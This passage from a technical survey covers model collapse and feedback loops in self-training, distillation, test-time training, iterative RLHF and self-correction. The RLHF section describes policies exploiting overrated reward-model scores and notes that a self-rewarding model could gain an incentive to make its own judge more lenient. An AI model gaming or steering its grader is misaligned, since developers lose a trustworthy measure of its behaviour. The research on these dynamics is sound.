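Keeping old data limits the harm but doesn't make the loop useful. In the regression example, the final error is up to 64% higher than if the developer had fitted the first batch and stopped. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a model trained on an accumulated pool can be worse than one trained on the real data alone.

The limit of 1.645 also holds only if the errors average zero. Suppose every model-made batch instead adds the same bias $b$, perhaps because the developer samples at a low temperature. With accumulation, round $i$ contributes $b/i$, and the sum of these terms grows without limit. After 100 fits the bias is $4.2\,b$, compared with $99\,b$ under replacement, so accumulation greatly slows the growth of a steady bias but does not stop it. The experiment at a temperature of 0.3 showed no such harm after four rounds,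 but growth this slow would be hard to detect so early.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on photographs of faces. When generated faces replaced the training data, the networks eventually produced a single kind of face. When they were added to it instead, the test error still rose, but much more slowly, and new faces lost details such as glasses. The network could still reproduce glasses when given a real photograph that contained them.

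Adding fresh real data in every round helps, but how much is needed depends on how the model learns. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, assume that the learner can't tell real examples from synthetic ones and keeps them all. When the learner estimates an average, the variance after $t$ rounds falls as $1/t$ if synthetic data make up at most half of each batch. With 90% synthetic data it falls roughly as $1/t^{0.2}$, so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds.

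For classification, Amin and colleagues prove that repeated fitting can stop improving once more than half of the new labels come from the model, even when the task is only to find the point on a line that separates two classes. Suppose the first model mislabels one region. If 60% of the later labels there come from the model and 40% are correct, most labels in the region are still wrong, and the fit with the fewest errors keeps the mistake. Adding more data at the same ratio only makes a wrong majority more certain. They also show that other algorithms can learn the correct classifier at any level of contamination, but they don't consider how much computation those algorithms need.

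In Hardt's formula, by contrast, a small share of outside data was enough. The model reproduces the proportions in its data, so a minority of true answers moves it partway towards the truth. Such a minority has no effect on a classifier that picks the most common label. Language models can behave either way, depending on the sampling temperature.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, identify a failure that happens before the final fit. Some statistical methods first discard inputs that seem irrelevant, and repeated relabelling can make a relevant input seem irrelevant. They tested this on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. Over successive rounds, the selected measurements differed more and more from those that the real labels would have selected. The final model then made larger errors even when it trained on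 real labels, because the selection step had discarded useful information. Accumulation prevents this only if relevant inputs still rank above irrelevant ones in the pooled data, however large the pool is.

### The dispute over whether collapse is a realistic threat

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) finds eight definitions of collapse in the literature, some of which conflict. It argues that many prominent results rely on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all earlier data after every round, and that ordinary practice avoids the most widely stated collapse scenarios. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, see a practical risk wherever developers repeatedly reuse synthetic data, and stress that the damage can appear within a few rounds.

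Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if a model's error stays bounded. *Context Collapse* describes theoretical work that uses a stricter standard and finds that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Both findings could be true of the same model. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret a 2023 experiment on generated faces. Alemohammad and colleagues, who reported it, concluded that a fixed stock of real images only delays the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues see an error that levels off.

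How fast variety seems to disappear also depends on how it is measured. In the bell-curve example with a million samples per round, the average variance would take almost 700,000 rounds to halve. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, accept that variance loss is usually too slow to matter, but find that image generators lose variety much faster. They repeatedly replaced the training data of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, with the models' own outputs. Starting from 32,768 photographs, the models first generated new images, but after several rounds they could only copy images from their training set. The images had gathered into tight clusters while their overall range had hardly changed, so a developer who measured only the range would have missed the loss.

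*Position* has the stronger case when models train on web text, because the old text is still available. Its case is weaker for self-training after pre-training. In the Llama 2 experiment, the data that turned $M_2$ into $M_3$ came only from $M_2$. Such a loop discards its old data, but it continues from the old weights, which most collapse experiments don't do.

### Recursive pre-training of OLMo-2

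Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested retraining without grading on the open models OLMo-2 7B and 13B. They chose these models partly because the training text is public, so they could measure perplexity on it. In each round, the model wrote one billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. The next round used only new text from the updated model. Each generated passage began with 0, 3 or 64 tokens of real text. After three rounds, the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading had fallen in every setting, and perplexity had risen.

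| Model | Real tokens at the start of each passage | Benchmark average, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 → 58.6 | 11.04 → 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 → 58.4 | 11.04 → 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 → 59.0 | 11.04 → 12.01 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 → 63.1 | 9.61 → 10.07 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.12 |

The damage is consistent but small. Perplexity rose by 5% to 9%, whereas three replacements raised it by more than 70% in the small model that trained from scratch on TinyStories. The old weights probably explain much of this difference, since they preserve earlier learning much as a pool of old data does. But the two experiments also differ in model size and data, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

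The one exception to the pattern was that the 13B model's perplexity improved from 9.61 to 9.32 after its first round without a real opening, although its score fell on all six benchmarks. By the third round, its perplexity was worse too.

Nakamura and colleagues checked whether the training procedure caused the decline by running it on one billion tokens of real text. On a curated corpus, the 7B model's average rose from 59.9 to 60.6, compared with a fall to 59.7 on its own text. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3 on the real text and fell to 64.5 on its own. These results suggest that the generated text was the cause. In another row of the same comparison, the 7B model's average rises to 66.3 after more training on its original corpus. That would put it above the original 13B model after only a billion extra tokens, so the figure looks like an error and shouldn't count as evidence.

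They also had the model generate three times as much text and kept a third of it, chosen by the model's own perplexity. No version scored above the original model's 59.9 after one round, and perplexity on the original corpus still got worse. This filter uses only the model's own probabilities, unlike a verifier that can check answers. Lower text quality may explain the decline better than loss of variety, because the measured diversity of the generated text had no consistent relation to performance. When GPT-4o compared the 7B model's unprompted text with the original corpus, it preferred the corpus in 86% of comparisons after the first round and 98% after the third.

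Nakamura and colleagues conclude that self-improvement probably depends on people adding outside intelligence to the training pipeline. Their experiments are strong evidence that plain self-training fails, but they didn't test such pipelines. Zhang, Bai and colleagues improved a model's coding with one round of self-distillation and no grading, but people had chosen the programming problems. The sampling settings may also have helped by removing noise, as the first few fits do in the ridge example, where this benefit outweighs the loss of detail.

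### When the teacher can see the answer

In on-policy self-distillation, outside information enters through extra context given to one copy of the model, the teacher. The other copy, the student, gets only the question. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts instead of text the teacher wrote.

The student first writes an attempt. At each token, the teacher reads the question, the extra context $z$ and the attempt so far, $s$, and assigns a probability $q_T(a \mid s,z)$ to every possible next token $a$. The student assigns probabilities $p_\theta(a \mid s)$ without seeing $z$. The update then reduces the difference between them:

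$$\sum_a q_T(a \mid s,z)\,\log \frac{q_T(a \mid s,z)}{p_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) credits this method to Zhao and colleagues (2026). Its own version caps each term of the sum at 0.05, which limits the influence of any single token.

In the jacket example, suppose the student has written "the price then rises by 25% of" and gives \$60 a 40% probability and \$80 a 60% probability. A teacher that is given the \$75 solution might give \$60 a 90% probability. The update moves the student's probability for \$60 towards 90%, at the step where the student was likely to go wrong. A single score for the finished answer wouldn't identify that step.

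According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the extra context can be a worked solution, a demonstration, a failed test or an observation that the student won't have in use. A failed test is outside data, like an answer key, because the result comes from running the program. If the model writes the context itself and nobody checks it, the loop is again closed to new information. If the context doesn't change the teacher's probabilities, the teacher and an identical student agree at every token, so the model doesn't change. The designer also decides whether the teacher's weights stay frozen, follow the student's at intervals or track a moving average of them. If they stay frozen, mistakes the student learns can't change how the teacher judges later attempts.

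Several 2026 papers examine what the teacher should see and what the student learns from it, including *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* and *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*. This matters because a student can learn a bad habit even from a correct solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) observed performance drops of up to 40% in mathematical reasoning, along with shorter answers, across four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

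Kim and colleagues trace the drop to a loss of expressed uncertainty. A model working without the answer may write "wait, 25% of which price?" and correct itself. A teacher whose context includes the answer, \$75, gives such words a low probability, so the student learns to write as if it had the answer too. When Kim and colleagues varied the teacher's context, richer information suppressed more of these expressions. When training covered only a few kinds of task, performance on those tasks improved quickly, so a developer who tested only those tasks would see progress. Performance fell on unfamiliar problems, where expressing uncertainty and changing course is more useful.

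## Whether the harm comes from generated text or from the loop

The harm Nakamura and colleagues saw when they retrained OLMo-2 on its own text could have two causes. Generated text may simply be worse training data than human text, or the damage may come from the closed loop, in which each update changes the model that writes the next batch. Developers need better text if the first explanation is right, but if the loop is the cause, it may be enough to generate the text with an older copy of the model. Luo and colleagues designed their experiments on test-time training to distinguish these causes.

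### The harm from keeping the updates

Test-time training lets a model keep adjusting some of its weights while it is in use. A language model can look back over only a limited stretch of text, called its attention window, but the weight changes can preserve information from earlier text. Luo and colleagues used models designed for this, in three sizes with roughly 125M, 760M and 3B weights. The smallest looks back over 8,192 tokens and takes one training step after every 1,024 tokens.

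Each run lasted 128 chunks, or about 131,000 tokens. The model read eight chunks of a book and then wrote 105 chunks of its own, learning to predict each one after writing it. The other 15 chunks were tests on later passages from the same book. After each test the researchers restored the model's earlier state, so testing couldn't influence the run. In a comparison run, the model also wrote text and read it back, but the researchers discarded the update after every generated chunk.

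The tests measured loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The harm $H$ is the extra rise in loss, $L$, that comes from keeping the updates:

$$H = (L_{\text{last}} - L_{\text{first}})_{\text{kept}} - (L_{\text{last}} - L_{\text{first}})_{\text{discarded}}$$

At 125M, both runs started with a loss of 3.35. The loss ended at 6.39 with the updates and 3.38 without them, so $H$ is 3.01 nats. Each extra nat divides the typical probability of the right token by about 2.7.

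| Model | Harm $H$ in nats | Typical probability of the right token divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 3.01 | 20 |
| 760M | 6.00 | 400 |
| 3B | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, learning rate $10^{-4}$ | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 0.03 (not clearly above zero) | 1.03 |

The harm appears at all three sizes but doesn't grow steadily with size. The 760M and 3B models had different training histories, so the small figure for 3B is weak evidence that larger models are safer. Qwen3-4B is an ordinary language model with no special components for test-time training. Luo and colleagues updated four of its weight matrices with Adam, a standard training algorithm. At the higher learning rate, the same method lowered the loss by 0.17 nats when the model learned from human text, so the update rule itself works.

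Smaller updates are only a partial solution. In a separate series of runs at 125M, shrinking every update to a sixteenth of its size cut the harm from 1.19 nats to 0.39, but also cut the benefit of learning from human text by more than half.

The damage came late, as expected from the control argument. Over the first 16,000 tokens, the run that kept its updates stayed close to the one that discarded them, and its loss climbed only later. In the collapse experiments on TinyStories, the loss rose from the first rounds. A likely reason is that each of those rounds trained a whole new model, while training on one chunk here changes the weights very little.

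### A frozen generator, replayed text and single updates

The most informative control freezes the generator. The original model writes every chunk, and a separate copy trains on the chunks. The copy still learns from generated text and keeps every update, but its updates no longer affect the text it trains on next. The harm fell to 0.05 nats at 125M and 0.07 at 760M, a reduction of more than 98% in both cases. This confirms the prediction about freezing the generator, but it can't test the one about freezing the judge, because nothing in these runs grades the text.

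Generated text alone is therefore not enough to cause the damage. But the frozen generator keeps writing normal text, while the model in the closed loop writes worse and worse text. To separate the effect of that worsening text from the effect of the loop, Luo and colleagues recorded it and replayed it to a model that had adapted to different books.

Reading the recording without learning from it raised the 125M model's loss on human text by 1.61 nats above the control, because the bad text was still in the attention window. Reading it and learning from it raised the loss by 3.87 nats, so the weight updates added 2.27 nats. In the 3B model, the updates added 0.19 nats. A developer could clear the bad text from the window by starting a new session, but the changed weights would remain.

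The third control compares two identical copies of the model, only one of which keeps a given update. The table shows the average difference that one update makes at 125M, grouped by what happened earlier in the run.

| Earlier in the run | Change in loss on the generated chunk | Change in loss on the next human passage |
|---|---|---|
| Updates discarded | −0.137 | +0.005 |
| Updates on a frozen generator's text | −0.145 | +0.002 |
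| Closed loop | −0.035 | +0.038 |

After a closed loop, the improvement on the generated chunk is much smaller and the increase in loss on human text is much larger. That increase grows during the run, from 0.006 nats for the first generated chunk to 0.113 nats for the 97th. With a frozen generator, it stays near 0.001 nats after the start.

The gradients help explain the change. A gradient is the direction of weight change that would alter the loss fastest, and the cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. When the model had discarded its earlier updates, the gradients for its own text and for the next human passage were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine of −0.005. After a closed loop they were slightly opposed, with an average of −0.093. Individual updates that conflicted more with the human passage also tended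 to do more harm.

### Distance moved in weight space

Luo and colleagues write that "feedback, not parameter drift" amplifies the harm from keeping updates. They define drift as the distance between the current and initial weights, divided by the size of the initial weights. The table, from a separate series of runs on eight books, gives the full comparison behind the earlier finding that larger weight changes don't necessarily do more damage.

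| Training text after the opening chunks | Distance moved | Final loss on human text |
|---|---|---|
| None (updates discarded) | 0.50% | 3.68 |
| The model's own, in a closed loop | 0.86% | 6.51 |
| A frozen generator's | 1.39% | 3.75 |
| Human | 1.76% | 3.32 |

In control theory, drift means movement of any size that the measured error doesn't restrain. Anderson's bursting example shows that a small drift can do harm when a larger one doesn't. Suppose the controller's gain $p$ is 2.1, and the other gain adjusts so that the output can rest on target. Raising $p$ by 0.2 makes the plant unstable, while lowering it by 0.9 gives the best possible controller.

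The experiment therefore rules out distance as the explanation, but not drift in the control sense. The single updates support that kind of drift, because they lower the loss on the text the model is training on, so that loss can't prevent the changes that make the model worse at predicting human text.

### Why the spacing of real text matters

Luo and colleagues also replaced some of the 105 generated chunks with real ones and kept every update. The table orders the schedules by their longest unbroken run of generated chunks.

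| Real chunks | Arrangement | Longest run of the model's own chunks | Harm in nats | Share of harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Evenly spread | 3 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 21 | Evenly spread | 4 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 11 | Evenly spread | 8 | 0.44 | 37% |
| 33 | Bunched | 12 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 5 | Evenly spread | 17 | 1.03 | 87% |
| 0 | – | 105 | 1.19 | 100% |

The same 33 real chunks left ten times as much harm when they came in bunches. Across all six schedules, harm rose with the length of the longest uninterrupted run. The amount of real text predicted harm less well, since 11 evenly spread chunks left less harm on average than 33 bunched ones. But the uncertainty ranges for those two schedules overlap, so that difference could be due to chance.

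This result goes beyond Hardt's formula, in which the order of the rounds makes no difference. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that errors in one round cause more errors in later rounds.

As an illustration, suppose each chunk the model writes raises the damage from $d$ to $d + 0.03 + d^2$, and each real chunk halves it. If one real chunk follows every two of the model's own, the damage never exceeds 0.16. If six real chunks follow every twelve, the ratio is the same, but the first twelve raise the damage to 12. The six real chunks bring it down to 0.19, and the model's next seven chunks raise it past 12 again. The rising damage from single updates in the experiment suggests that something similar happened there.

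The spacing result also fits persistent excitation, which requires data in every window. But two other experiments suggest a different mechanism. In one, Luo and colleagues reset the adjustable weights to their initial values at fixed intervals. Resetting them every 8 chunks left 6% of the harm, and every 32 chunks left 64%. A reset helps because it ends the run before the damage has built up, since it supplies no information about the right weights.

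In the other experiment, the model read a real chunk in every eighth position but did not learn from it. Its final loss was 1.57 nats lower than when it skipped those positions. The real text could lower the loss only through the attention window, by improving what the model wrote next or how it predicted the test passage. In control theory, by contrast, exciting data help because the controller learns its parameters from them.

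Persistent excitation also requires variety, but this experiment changed only the amount and timing of the real text. It doesn't show, for instance, whether regular chunks from one book would protect a model's arithmetic. The practical lesson, which is narrower than the control theorem, is that developers should limit how long a model trains on its own text without interruption.

### Repetition and the chance of recovery

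By the end of the closed loop, fewer than 1% of the two-token sequences in the 125M model's text were distinct, compared with 85% when the model discarded its updates and 88% for a frozen generator. Text this repetitive gives the model little information it can use to recover.

Training on human text could still correct the damaged 125M models. In these models, the gradients for pairs of human passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.13 in models that had discarded their updates. Different passages would therefore correct the model in similar ways, but a model in a fully closed loop never trains on human text.

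Not every run fails. Luo and colleagues sampled passages from 24 closed-loop runs and measured how much learning from each passage harmed a fresh model. Between the start and the end of the runs, the average harm rose from 0.04 to 0.75 nats, while the median fell from 0.04 to 0.006. All the values above 0.5 nats came from four runs. Once a run's text had become this harmful, every later passage they sampled from that run was too. A developer who tried the loop a few times could easily see no problem.

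Repetition is a useful warning sign but not the whole cause of the harm. Penalising repeated tokens during generation cut the final harm from 3.01 to 0.88 nats and nearly stopped its growth. Sampling from the model's full distribution, instead of excluding the least likely tokens, cut it to 1.45 nats, but the loss was still rising quickly at the end. With full sampling, the average gradient is zero before adjustments such as clipping, so the damage may come from uncorrected random errors. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduced the harm to 2.22 nats, even though lower temperatures make text more predictable.

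Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied the same problem in agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. During each task, their agents trained on text from that task. In failed attempts, this text became repetitive early and stayed that way, while successful attempts kept producing new material. Wang and colleagues reduced the training weight of tokens in repeated sequences. On simulated household tasks, one model completed 50.7% without training, 53.1% with ordinary training on its own text and 55.7% with the reduced weights. In the much longer runs of Luo and colleagues, 54% of the harm remained after similar weighting.

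Luo and colleagues also tested agents that learned from their own actions. On a simulated shopping site, the closed loop raised the average reward from 0.33 to 0.44, but the share of fully correct purchases fell from 16% to 10.5%, a decline that developers would have missed if they tracked only the average reward. When a frozen generator chose the actions, the share of fully correct purchases was 18%.

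A larger agent completed 87% of 134 unfamiliar household tasks without learning. With the closed loop, two of three runs completed none, while the third completed 83% with the smaller of two update sizes. An acceptance test that Luo and colleagues call Settlement prevented these complete failures.

### When retraining on self-influenced data settles

The frozen generator cuts the link from the model's weights to its future data. Performative prediction, the theory of models that influence their own data, gives a condition on how strong that link can be. It uses three quantities:

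- $\varepsilon$ limits how far the distribution of data moves when the weights move by one unit.
- $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the weights change.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest curvature of the loss, which must be positive everywhere.

Compare two models whose weights are a distance $\delta$ apart. The data they bring about differ by at most $\varepsilon\delta$, so the gradients differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon\delta$. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, its lowest point moves by at most $\beta\varepsilon\delta/\gamma$. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the result for many rounds:

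$$\|\theta_t - \theta_{\text{PS}}\| \le \Big(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^t\, \|\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{PS}}\|$$

If the factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that it settles on a single stable model $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ wherever it starts. With a factor of 0.5, less than 0.1% of the initial distance to $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ remains after ten rounds. The factor in the earlier coin example was 0.2. Freezing the generator sets $\varepsilon$ to zero.

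In Hardt's formula, the factor is the share of training text that a model generated. It is 1, the borderline case, when a model trains only on its own ungraded text, and 0.95 when 5% of the text comes from outside.

The condition would be more useful if developers could measure the factor. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure it in his simplest model. The coin forecast moved from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.24, so the factor is the second change divided by the first, $0.04/0.2 = 0.2$. The forecast should then settle at $0.2 + 0.04/(1-0.2) = 0.25$, and it does. The calculation fails if the outside world changes between rounds.

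Sampling errors complicate the measurement because each round inherits errors from earlier ones. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) work out how these errors accumulate in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. If a single parameter carries a share $a$ of its error into the next round, and each round adds new error with variance $s^2$, the variance approaches $s^2/(1-a^2)$. With $a=0.9$, that is 5.3 times the variance from one round, and a 95% confidence interval that ignores the older errors would contain the stable value only about 61% of the time. Gao and colleagues found intervals that were much too narrow in several experiments. They also applied their method to a language-model system whose router, the part that selects which responses to sample, learned from those responses.

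If the factor is above 1, there may be no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) includes a known example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast jump between 0 and 1 forever. If the forecaster averages all outcomes so far, the forecast goes from 0 to 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.6, and approaches 0.5. Keeping old data stabilises this loop, as it did in the accumulation experiments.

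Farina and Perdomo prove a more general result for no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer picks at random among all the successive models, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on the data that results from using the mixture. The result holds however strongly the models influence the data. But the usual no-regret guarantees assume a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which large neural networks don't have. So neither this result nor the contraction condition guarantees that a language-model loop will settle.

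Even a guarantee of stability would not ensure that the stable model is good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that retraining can converge to the worst possible model. Suppose a model with parameter $\theta$ has loss $\theta^2/2 - z\theta$, and the data $z$ average $0.8\,\theta$. At $\theta = 1$, the loss is −0.30. Retraining moves $\theta$ to 0.8, which would lower the loss to −0.32 if the data stayed the same. But the data average then falls to 0.64, and the loss rises to −0.19. Each further round also lowers the loss on the current data but raises it once the data change, and the model converges to zero, where the loss is at its maximum.

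### The policy's influence on its future reward model

Similar reasoning applies when a separate model grades the language model's answers and is also trained on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model, or policy, learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In iterative RLHF, developers also retrain the reward model on the current policy's answers.

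Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, calculate how a change in the policy affects its reward once that retraining is included. Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the predicted reward minus the KL penalty, for a policy with weights $\theta$ and a reward model with weights $\phi$. Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model's weights after it has trained on this policy's answers. By the chain rule,

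$$\frac{d}{d\theta} J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

Ordinary RLHF uses the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, accounts for how the policy's answers change the reward model. Without the second term, the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. By the time retraining corrects those scores, the policy may have found other overrated answers.

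Calculating steering exactly takes too much computation for a large model. A simpler version replaces the reward $r$ with $r - c\,(r-U)$, where $U$ is the answer's true value and $c$ is larger when training on the answer would change its score more. In the jacket example, suppose the reward model scores the wrong answer 0.9 and the right one 0.6, while their true values are 0 and 1. With $c = 0.5$, the adjusted scores are 0.45 and 0.8, so the right answer now scores higher.

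Gauthier and colleagues first tested this in a small simulation with a known best action. The ordinary policy approached that action and then moved away, while the corrected policy reached it. Using a reward model with larger layers mostly removed the problem without the correction. Keeping all past data also helped a lot, but enlarging the store of recent examples from 1 to 500 did not help consistently. The missing term is only part of the explanation, since a reward model with enough capacity or data left the policy few errors to exploit.

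They then trained a language model with a billion weights, using a frozen copy of the same model in place of human raters. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, another model preferred the corrected policy's answers in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. But this version used the frozen model's scores to choose which answers to train on, and ordinary RLHF did not, so the extra information could account for the gain. A version that estimated the reward model's errors from its latest changes won only 55%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties, which is weak evidence from a single training run.

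The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss curves upwards in every direction. Gauthier and colleagues checked this at 81 points during training in the small simulation, and the assumption failed at all of them. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one based on their formula.

Gauthier and colleagues leave self-rewarding models, in which the policy and judge share weights, to future work. In their experiments, training on an overrated answer tends to lower its score because the labels come from outside the loop. This correction may not carry over to self-rewarding models. If the self-judge supplies the labels, the same training can raise the score further. A policy that accounted for its influence on the judge would then have an incentive to make the judge more lenient.

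## When repeated self-correction helps and when it does harm

Self-refinement leaves the model's weights fixed, so a bad revision can't damage the model, but it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. More rounds help only if the model corrects more errors than it introduces.

### A two-state model of revision

Let $A_t$ be the share of questions that the model answers correctly after $t$ rounds of revision. The error correction rate $c$ is the share of wrong answers that one round turns into right ones. The error introduction rate $i$ is the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones. After the next round, the right answers are the old ones that survive plus the newly corrected ones:

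$$A_{t+1} = A_t\,(1-i) + (1-A_t)\,c$$

Accuracy rises if the gain $(1-A_t)\,c$ is larger than the loss $A_t\,i$, which means

$$\frac{c}{i} > \frac{A_t}{1-A_t}$$

If both rates stay constant, accuracy stops changing when the gain equals the loss. This happens at

$$A^* = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

Subtracting $A^*$ from both sides of the first equation gives the speed of approach:

$$A_t - A^* = (1-c-i)^t\,(A_0 - A^*)$$

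Suppose each round corrects 20% of the wrong answers and makes 5% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy then approaches $0.20/(0.20 + 0.05)$, or 80%, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap.

| Round | Accuracy, starting at 90% | Accuracy, starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 78.9% |

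Individual answers keep changing after the average accuracy settles. At 80%, each round still turns 4% of all answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right. The average can fail to settle only in extreme cases. For example, a model that always switches its answer on yes-or-no questions has both rates at 1, so its accuracy would alternate between 90% and 10% indefinitely if it started at 90%.

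The largest loss comes in the first round, although the control argument implies that damage should come late. Parameter drift builds up because the weights store each small change. When the weights are fixed and revision corrects and introduces errors at constant rates, a new error doesn't make further errors more likely, so revision can do harm without the harm compounding. Retraining removes this protection because new weights can change both rates.

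### Why accurate models are easier to harm

For self-correction to raise accuracy, $c/i$, the rate of correcting wrong answers divided by the rate of spoiling right ones, must exceed 1 at 50% accuracy, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The threshold rises because a more accurate model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that at 95% accuracy, no correction rate can make up for spoiling more than one right answer in 19.

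This arithmetic helps explain an old dispute. Self-Refine had brought large gains on average, but hardly any in mathematics. Huang and colleagues then argued that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In their test, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems at first and 183 after one round of revision. Reitich notes that only nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, or 4% to 9% of them. When an answer key was used to exclude right answers from revision, the number solved rose to 195, so the model corrected four of the nine errors.

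Other work from the time also suggested that checking was the weak step. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that models often did worse at reasoning and planning when they checked their own work, while reliable outside checkers helped. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no consensus on when self-correction works.

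More recent measurements give both rates directly. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models on one round of revision without outside feedback. Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The table shows four combinations. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | $c$ | $i$ | $c/i$ | Ratio needed | Change in points |
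|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.6 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors, and the smaller one changed its right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points, while the larger one lost 1.1. The smaller model started at only 17.4%, which is very low given that the older Llama 2 70B scored about 60% on the same problems in the self-rewarding experiment. Part of its gain may therefore come from the format of the second attempt.

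*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction, because they already avoid the easy ones. If so, $c$ falls as models become more accurate, while the ratio needed rises.

### Self-correction as feedback control

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, treat the model as both the controller and the plant. They use the two-state model to decide when to iterate, and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of everyday reasoning. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and didn't change for o4-mini. GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy. (The abstract gives the total as seven models, although these results add up to eight.)

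Liu and Meng report that an introduction rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that didn't, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which had a rate of about 0.2%. But their own formula implies that this boundary can't apply to every model. A model that corrects 10% of its errors breaks even at an introduction rate of about 0.5% if its accuracy is 95%, but at 10% if its accuracy is 50%. Two of the models in Zhang's experiment gained accuracy even though their introduction rates were 1.4% and 4.2%.

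Liu and Meng's strongest evidence comes from changing the prompt. When GPT-4o-mini had to verify its answer before revising it, the rate at which it changed correct answers to wrong ones fell from 2% to zero, and a 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. A steady rate of 2% can lower accuracy by at most two points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The new prompt made almost no difference to models that were already below the boundary. Even GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing over its initial accuracy, because the prompt stopped it from introducing errors but didn't make it better at correcting them. Liu and Meng think that a higher correction rate probably requires training.

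Prompts can also lower accuracy. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K falls round by round when the prompt includes "Are you sure?". Zhang compared five instructions on BoolQ, using the same initial answers from 11 models. Average accuracy fell with all five, and least with a neutral instruction. More forceful instructions to switch answers changed more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

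### Whether the rates stay constant

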